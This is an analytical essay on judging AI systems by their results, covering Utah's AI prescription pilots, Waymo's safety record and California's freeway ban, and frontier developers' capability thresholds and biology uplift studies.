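The outcomes that matter to patients are bleeding, blood pressure control and running out of medicine. The Office plans to measure most outcomes of this kind in later phases, and its three-month report acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Both Doctronic and the Office cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. The estimate is a poor guide to what the pilot could achieve. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, and that share includes patients who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help. Although nobody has measured the benefit, it could still be large enough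 to justify some risk.

### What 250 cases can rule out

Suppose, generously, that reviewers notice every serious error and find none in *n* renewals. If the system makes serious errors at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in the calculation for random tests. The highest rate that is still plausible, using the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

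Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 cases the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%, so a perfect first phase would be compatible with about one serious error in every 83 renewals. The last column of this table shows how likely reviewers would be to meet an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals:

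| Renewals reviewed | Highest plausible rate if none has a serious error | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Doctronic's original first two phases would provide the evidence in the row for 1,250 if each patient made one request. That evidence is much better, but pharmacies would receive the last 1,000 renewals before any doctor had looked at them.

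These limits also assume that later patients resemble the first ones. The first patients chose to use a new AI service, and according to the Office's memorandum, nobody knows how they differ from everyone else. If they were younger or took fewer medicines, the system would have started with easier cases.

For a particular danger, *n* is the number of cases in which that danger arises. If 2% of renewals involve a harmful interaction, as in the invented test of assistants A and B, a group of 250 renewals would include only about five such cases.

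Assistant B, which ignores interactions, could even meet Legion's standard for the first phase, which requires more than 98% agreement in 250 requests and so allows at most four disagreements. If doctors caught every interaction and queried nothing else, B would have about a 44% chance of passing. It would almost certainly fail the second phase, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000, but by then pharmacies would have received about 20 renewals with a harmful interaction. One remedy is to judge serious disagreements separately from trivial ones and to require more cases involving the known dangers before prior review ends.

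The calculation also holds only for the system that doctors reviewed. Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often doctors thought it too cautious. That would help patients whose requests it had needlessly held up. But the tuned system might also approve some requests that it had rightly passed to a doctor, so the earlier cases would no longer show how safe its approvals are. At the least, Doctronic should run the new version on the old cases, and doctors should review a fresh set in advance.

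Monthly sampling is a weak safeguard against rare errors. If reviewers check a random 5% of renewals, each serious error has a one-in-20 chance of being sampled. On average, the system will have made 20 such errors by the time a reviewer sees one, or ten if reviewers check 10%. Complaints and hospital reports may reveal some errors sooner, but a patient who bleeds after taking an unsuitable drug may never learn that the renewal was a mistake. Reviewing all renewals of the riskiest drugs and a smaller share of the others would use doctors' time better.

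### A first prescription for acne

Utah went further in October 2026 with a pilot by Nolla Health, whose system can diagnose acne and prescribe a treatment the patient hasn't had before. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the pilot to run for 12 months from launch.

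Nolla's task is harder than Doctronic's because the system has to make the diagnosis, but its drugs are much less dangerous. It may prescribe only a few topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. An unsuitable cream might irritate a patient's skin, whereas an unsuitable blood thinner could kill them. The system also has to turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

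Utah also seems to have learnt from the argument over Doctronic. In the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To move on, the system needs at least 95% agreement and must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment. Doctors then review its prescriptions weekly, after the fact, and in the final stage they audit at least 10% each month. The company must report any serious adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription.

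The rule on hard stops is a better safety standard than an agreement rate because it concentrates on the errors most likely to do harm. But its strength also depends on how many such cases the system sees. The Office requires a clean record across "hundreds of cases". If 5% of 300 patients had a hard stop, the system would face only 15. Even if it caught all 15, it could plausibly still miss up to 18% of hard stops. Nolla could reduce this uncertainty with little effort by running several hundred invented patients with hard stops through the system. Some of them should mention a pregnancy only in passing or give contradictory answers, as real patients do.

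### When could doctors stop checking renewals?

The standard should depend on the drug. Wrongly renewing an allergy tablet rarely does lasting harm, so 250 well-reviewed cases might be enough to stop approving each renewal in advance. Doctronic would need much stronger evidence for blood thinners, where a 1.2% rate of serious errors would be unacceptable.

That evidence should begin with a test that avoids the weaknesses of the current figures. Independent doctors would review about 3,000 requests to renew blood thinners and decide whether to approve each one, using the patient's full health record and without seeing the system's recommendation. If the system didn't wrongly approve any renewal that posed a serious danger, its rate of such errors would probably be below 1 in 1,000. The test should also include about 300 cases for each major known danger, such as failing kidneys or a recent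 bleed. Where the system and a doctor disagreed, a panel would decide which was right, so that the system wouldn't be marked wrong when the doctor had missed something.

A randomised trial should follow, because even a perfect score on that test wouldn't show what happens to patients. Half the patients would get renewals that a doctor had approved in advance, and half would get them directly from the system. Doctors would read the direct renewals within a day and step in if one looked dangerous, and the researchers would count each intervention as a failure of the system. The state lists clinical trials among its long-term options for regulating medical AI, along with a "digital residency" modelled on doctors' training.

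Suppose 1% of patients have a serious problem with their medicine in the 90 days after a renewal. If advance approval makes no difference, the trial would need about 4,900 patients in each half to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of half a percentage point. That is about as many patients as took part in the Kenyan trial of AI help for clinical officers. Utah may not have enough people on blood thinners who want to use the service, but several states could run the trial together. They should also record how many days patients in each half went without their medicine. If direct renewal shortened those gaps and did not increase the number of serious problems, Utah would have good grounds to stop requiring a doctor's approval for that group of drugs.

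## Are good average outcomes enough? Driverless cars

Utah has little evidence yet about patient outcomes, but there is plenty about how driverless cars perform. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Driving is therefore the best available test of the claim that regulators can judge a system by its results and ignore whether it understands anything.

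A learner in Britain can get a full licence after about 40 minutes on the road with an examiner, even if she meets no roadworks, ambulances or drunk pedestrians. Like a doctor's examiners, the driving examiner takes most of what matters for granted. He checks that she can read a number plate from 20 metres, and then assumes that she sees the way other people do. He doesn't test whether she recognises a man in a hard hat as a man, or whether she would stop at a row of cones with workers behind it. He can assume these things because she has had at least 17 years of practice at them and wants to stay alive.

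A driverless car has no such background, so its developers have to supply each of these abilities. A car that lacks one could still drive perfectly for 40 minutes.

### The careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Driverless vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with them than without them. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

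British law already judges human drivers by this standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. Before the Act, the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart also considered a lower standard based on the average driver, and another based on a driver who is never at fault in an accident. The people they consulted agreed only that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general.

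The Department for Transport published the draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (June 2026). To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. Its technical standards need separate approval, and the government must report every year on how the authorised fleet is performing. The ten principles describe how a vehicle should behave. For example, it should obey temporary restrictions at roadworks and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. Officials have also adapted the framework that examiners use to test human drivers, initially to assess commercial pilot schemes. None of the principles requires a vehicle to understand the road, and the department decided to deal with explainability elsewhere.

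The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large driverless fleet to supply the data, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. These are good reasons not to demand such figures before authorisation. But the department also assumes that if vehicles show the right behaviours, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That inference is reasonable for a learner driver, about whom the examiner can take a lot for granted, but it is much weaker for a machine, which makes the yearly monitoring very important.

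The consultation closed in September 2026. In *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the full system to start in the second half of 2027.

California has driverless cars in commercial service. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits in stages, first for testing with a person at the wheel, then for testing without one, and then for deployment to the public. It can restrict a permit if it finds a hazard, without having to show that the cars are worse than human drivers.

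### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The published rates imply about 182 such crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers. The figures include crashes that weren't the Waymo car's fault.

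Waymo's researchers estimated the human figure from police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. They also raised the number of injury crashes, since about 32% of those involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Without this last correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

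Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer, although it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and made its data open to anyone. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They compared the crashes that passed this test with human drivers' police-reported crashes, without estimating how many crashes were never reported to the police.

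| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The crash rates in the two analyses differ by a factor of more than two, partly because the analyses count different incidents and draw the city boundaries differently. But their estimates of the reduction are almost identical, so the result is unlikely to come from one team's choice of method. For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 68%. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had too few crashes to draw any conclusion. They had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because no national rule requires companies to report it.

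One bias favours Waymo. Nearly half of its cars in the crashes that IIHS counted were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

A more basic objection, made by Streetsblog USA (2026), is that the human average is too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating an average that includes bad drivers doesn't make a fleet "safe". A crash rate for careful drivers alone is hard to calculate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while drunk or looking at their phones. But even if careful and competent drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. To match Waymo, their rate would have to be less than a fifth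 of the average.

Waymo probably meets the British standard on city streets like these, if the standard is about injuries. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts point out that the data are limited to urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. None of these cities gets much snow, either.

### What 270 million miles can show about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring them takes far more driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how much. There were about 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was no higher than that.

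That distance seemed out of reach. The most any developer had driven was about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016), and 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than 12 years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove such cars safe before their release. Waymo got its mileage by starting a commercial service in a few cities and collecting most of the evidence afterwards.

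Waymo's total mileage is now almost exactly the RAND figure, but this doesn't settle the question, because that figure assumes no deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistical comparison.

The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets. In the places IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would be about six over the distance Waymo's cars drove. If Waymo's cars had been involved in three, the difference could easily be luck.

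The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together and reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which works out to about three instead of 58. The three may be an undercount, since Waymo marks a case as unknown when it can't get the police report in time. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and closing it would take dozens of missing cases.

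All these figures combine many versions of Waymo's software. The company reasonably says that dividing the data by version would leave too little to analyse. But a regulator deciding about next month's version wants to know how that version drives. Even if the fleet covered five million miles a week, one version would take 55 weeks to reach 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have changed it by then.

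### California's freeway bar

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

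On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, a DMV spokesman calls the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working.

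*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's response that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing there. The company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept because it had already tried to fix the same problem before the November closure. It paused freeway rides over the problem in May, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, and resumed the service later in the year.

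Waymo has stopped driverless freeway rides in every city that had them, though its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. In California, the company cannot resume freeway rides until it shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo's safety statistics don't contradict the DMV, because both the company and IIHS left freeways out of their comparisons. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to analyse. In Nessler and colleagues' terms, the 82% figure and the bar apply to different domains.

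### Does a good average excuse a strange failure?

Suppose, though, that the freeway figures are eventually as good as the city ones, but the cars still occasionally drive into roadworks. Should a regulator accept that?

People who judge by averages would say yes, because a road worker hit by a robotaxi is no worse off than one hit by a drunk driver, and if robotaxis injure fewer people in total, banning them means more injuries. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes a similar argument against waiting until the technology is nearly flawless. Human drivers also fail in ways that Waymo's cars don't. "They have never run off the road into trees," Teoh says in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). We may find it more shocking when a robotaxi drives into roadworks mainly because we are used to people running off the road.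 Human drivers enter closed roadworks too. Waymo describes its mileage as more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, and people would probably make some very odd mistakes over that much driving.

The case against starts with what the average leaves out. A crash rate counts crashes, so a car that drives through a work zone and misses everyone adds nothing to it. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that human drivers have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million freeway miles and driverless cars have 0.02 in normal traffic. Suppose also that driverless cars enter work zones 0.5 times per million miles, and that each incursion has a chance *h* of seriously injuring someone. Their expected rate is then

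0.02 + 0.5*h*,

which exceeds the human rate if *h* is more than 16%. With only a dozen or so harmless incursions on record, *h* could plausibly be as high as about 22%. The total might therefore favour either side, and a clean record so far wouldn't tell a regulator which.

Even if driverless cars reduce harm overall, road workers may be worse off. They would bear most of the risk from incursions, while passengers and other drivers would get most of the benefit. The British draft says vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. That seems right, since the workers didn't choose to take part.

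A strange failure may also be a sign of others. If a learner drove through a row of cones, the examiner would fail her however well she drove otherwise, because he could no longer trust her to have the basic skills he had taken for granted. Those who think understanding predicts behaviour outside the test would distrust Waymo's cars for the same reason, since a car that doesn't register what cones and workers mean may also misread a flood or a crash scene. But the fault could be limited to how the software detects closures. Waymo's failure to fix it after the June recall is some evidence that the cause is less simple than the company hoped, but it doesn't prove that the cars generally lack understanding.

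Copies of one system tend to share its faults, so when three Waymo cars entered the same closure, the company had reason to worry about every car it runs. That is presumably why it stopped freeway rides in other states too.

These arguments justify keeping Waymo off freeways, where its cars have repeatedly failed in a known way and nobody has yet shown a benefit. They don't justify taking it off city streets, where the evidence of benefit is strong and removing the cars would put more people in human-driven ones. A regulator can treat the two differently because a permit can cover some roads and exclude others, much as a doctor's scope of practice covers some treatments and excludes others. California's decision was therefore reasonable, but some passengers may be hurt as a result, because those who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now go with human drivers or take longer routes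 on ordinary streets.

### The data that would decide it

The first thing missing is a freeway crash rate. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month, location, and whether a person was supervising. To answer this question, regulators would also need mileage by road type and software version. They could then compare Waymo's freeway crash rate with that of human drivers on the same stretches.

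They also need to know how often cars of each kind enter closed work zones. Cameras at a few hundred closures could count how many of each pass and how many enter, and record their speeds and how close they come to anyone. If human drivers entered once in every 20,000 passes, Waymo's cars would need about 60,000 passes without an incursion to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. While its driverless service is off the freeways, Waymo could start by running its software there with trained staff at the wheel, as it already does in freeway tests, and counting each time they had to steer away from a closure. It could also stage thousands of closures on test tracks and in simulation, with missing cones, contradictory signs and police officers waving traffic through.

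Near misses would give a better estimate of *h* than waiting for someone to be hit, because the car's speed and distance from workers show how close each incursion came to injuring one. If the cars were expected to cause fewer serious injuries overall than careful human drivers, and no more injuries to road workers than happen now, the DMV should lift the ban even if a car still occasionally drove in among the cones. If they were expected to cause fewer injuries overall but more to road workers, the DMV should keep them away from closures, for example by requiring road crews to report each closure in advance and Waymo to route around it.

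## What capability thresholds for frontier models measure

Regulators test driverless cars to find out whether they drive well enough to go on the road. Developers of frontier models also test them before release, but some of these tests measure dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a model seems to have reached the capability threshold for this, the developer adds stronger safeguards.

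The best-known thresholds are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and began before any law required them to.

### How a threshold works

The developer starts by naming a dangerous ability. According to the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so in those ways.

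Testers then choose tests that can stand in for the ability, because they can't have people try to make a real weapon. They use questions about laboratory problems, design tasks on a computer, planning exercises and practical work with harmless organisms. Each test leaves out part of the ability. For example, a model might answer every question about growing cells correctly and still be unable to help a beginner whose cells keep dying for a reason he can't describe.

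The testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which developers call elicitation. They may use a version with less safety training, so that it doesn't refuse, and give it software tools and plenty of time. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic set numbers for elicitation, such as using 1% of computing power for it. In 2024 the company replaced these numbers with a general aim of matching the effort a real attacker would make.

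Evaluators then compare the results with the threshold, but there is usually no pass mark. Since October 2024, Anthropic's staff have had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of running tests that the policy names in advance. In the current version of the policy, the company acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine the outcome.

If the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards. For biology, Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around those classifiers, and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI won't deploy a model at its "High" level until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

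*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its policy now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to doing alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

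Anthropic still promises to delay in a few situations, such as when it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model. It also plans to keep its existing biological safeguards in any case. But at the higher thresholds, the policy has become more like a statement of what ought to happen than a rule.

### One biological threshold in three frameworks

All three companies have a threshold for models that can help non-experts make weapons. Google DeepMind's wording here is from the September 2025 edition.

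| Company | Who gets the help | What the help achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Making known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

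The help has to be "significant" for Anthropic and "meaningful" for OpenAI, but neither company gives a number. It would be natural to measure it as a ratio:

uplift = chance of success with the model ÷ chance of success without it.

How much a model improves someone's chance of success depends on what they are assumed to have without it. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Suppose a novice had a 0.1% chance of success with those tools and has a 0.3% chance with any of today's leading models. Each model triples the chance since 2021 but adds nothing to what the novice could get from a competitor's model, so if competitors' models were the baseline, every developer could truthfully say that its own model made no difference. A fixed early baseline prevents this. Anthropic can still use its competitors' models to justify going ahead, but if that argument plays a major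 role, the decision needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board.

Google DeepMind's wording also brings in how many people will try. If *n* people a year attempt an attack, the model raises each one's chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and a successful attack kills *d* people, then

expected extra deaths = *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*d*.

If there were ten attempts a year, each successful attack killed 100,000 people, and the model again raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, it would add 2,000 expected deaths a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small chance of success can matter a great deal. Testing a model can't settle how large the risk is, because it doesn't reveal how many people want to commit mass murder.

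### A licence in reverse

None of these thresholds depends on whether the model understands biology. If the man in Searle's Chinese room handed out working instructions for a weapon, the developer would need the same safeguards whether or not the man could read what he had written. To this extent, the frameworks follow the first position, which is to test what a system does and leave understanding out.

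However, they reverse the logic of a licence:

| | Licence to renew prescriptions | Threshold for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Permission | Restrictions |
| Low score | No permission | No extra restrictions |
| More dangerous mistake | Overrating the system | Underrating it |
| Right test conditions | Ordinary clinic records | All the help an attacker could give |

The last row reverses the earlier advice to test a prescribing system on muddled records as they arrive. Someone trying to make a weapon will rephrase a question many times, so here testers should work as patiently to draw out the model's abilities as a good capacity assessor does with a confused patient.

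Capability thresholds also reverse the developer's incentives. A company seeking a licence wants the best score it can get, whereas one facing a threshold saves money and trouble if its model falls short, so it has less reason to work hard at eliciting the model's full capabilities.

A low score on a weapons test also doesn't show whether a model is fit for a job. A model that can't help anyone make a weapon may be good or bad at renewing prescriptions, which the test doesn't measure. A hospital deciding whether to use a model on a ward should therefore give no weight to its being "below the threshold". If anything, a model that knows a lot about drugs and infections is probably closer to the threshold than one that knows little.

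The most useful biology models may therefore face the tightest restrictions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic deals with this by offering one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

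### Laws that count compute and revenue

Legislators have mostly used triggers that are easier to measure than a dangerous ability. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Under Article 51, these are models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In practice the trigger is largely compute, because the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

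California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of what the model can do, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

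Compute is easy to estimate before anyone has tested the model. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's line. A developer can't lower this figure by making the model do badly on a test.

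Compute is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse as training methods improve. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency as an illustration of normal progress. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. A model with that ability would fall below California's threshold within a year and below the EU's within three, but it would be just as able to help with a weapon. Revenue has even less to do with danger. A revenue threshold reasonably spares small firms paperwork, but a small firm could still build a dangerous model.

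These triggers make more sense as a way of deciding which developers to watch. Under SB 53, developers that count as large by compute and revenue must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law largely leaves the choice of thresholds to them. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

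### Does a model help a novice in the laboratory?

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is to give it to some and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

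The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five without it (6.6%). Too few people finished to show whether AI helped or hurt. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the trial couldn't rule out the doubling it was designed to detect.

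Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

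Results are very different on a test made of questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology problems they could solve at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, often close to or above the accuracy of experts. On one task that involved writing code to work with DNA fragments, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. AI had no clear benefit on only one test, which required long written answers about virology.

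| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers at a computer | about 5% | over 17% |
| Core laboratory tasks completed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching them. Participants in Bean's study had similar trouble getting medical advice from chatbots.

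The laboratory trial is the better guide for a threshold about making weapons, but it doesn't show the worst that could happen. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so the trial didn't measure how much AI would help with those tasks. It used models from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer mistakes with sequences. A determined attacker could also practise for longer than eight weeks. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI companies, which would presumably welcome a low figure, but the assessment was blind, so it is hard to see how that could have influenced the result.

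Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. So testers who rely on users' impressions could easily misjudge the size of the benefit.

In May 2025, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping novices. The trial doesn't prove that the safeguards were unnecessary, since a true doubling of the success rate would have been a good reason for them.

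### Anthropic's judgements on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. The difficult decisions in 2026 have concerned CB-2, which covers novel weapons. To reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace scarce experts, because getting their help is now the main obstacle. Under the policy, a model is over the threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities design and use a weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19, and Anthropic judges the model's effect against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

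In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card (a report on a model's tests) for its June 2026 release, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, in the *System Card* dated 1 September 2026.

Claude Opus 5.5 was released three weeks later. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) places it at CB-1 but not CB-2, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Fable models.

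This reasoning is sound only if the judgement on Mythos 5.1 was right, and outside reviewers had doubts about how well anyone could tell. Their *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to work with third parties on new CB-2 tests, run more tests with human participants, and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last added an automated CB-2 test in May, when it asked Claude Opus 4.8 to design RNA sequences.

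In November, the evidence on Mythos 5.2 included an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other concerned rare-earth elements. Experts graded the teams' reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Some of the results look alarming. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other scenario. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the teams used the full 16 hours, or two working days, the model saved them nearly nine-tenths of the time.

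The main counterevidence is that no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered. Many people would call this a lack of understanding, but the graders could find it without a theory of understanding, just by reading the plans and seeing that they probably wouldn't work.

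The feasibility scores are the better evidence for this decision. A team can save two weeks of reading and still need the specialist, and the participants' own estimates of how much the model helped may be as unreliable as those in the novices' trial. Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 therefore seems right, and Mowshowitz agrees. But he asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and Anthropic hasn't published one. A feasibility score of 5 might have been enough, or Anthropic might have cited new weaknesses to argue that the model was still below the threshold.

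He also worries that this method might miss a sudden jump in ability. It could miss a slow rise too. If Anthropic clears each model because it is only modestly better than the last, ten modest improvements could add up to crossing the threshold without any one of them looking decisive.

### Who decides, and who has to prove what?

Developers both write the thresholds and judge whether their own models have reached them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes the stronger security standard in the framework's latest edition but finds that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

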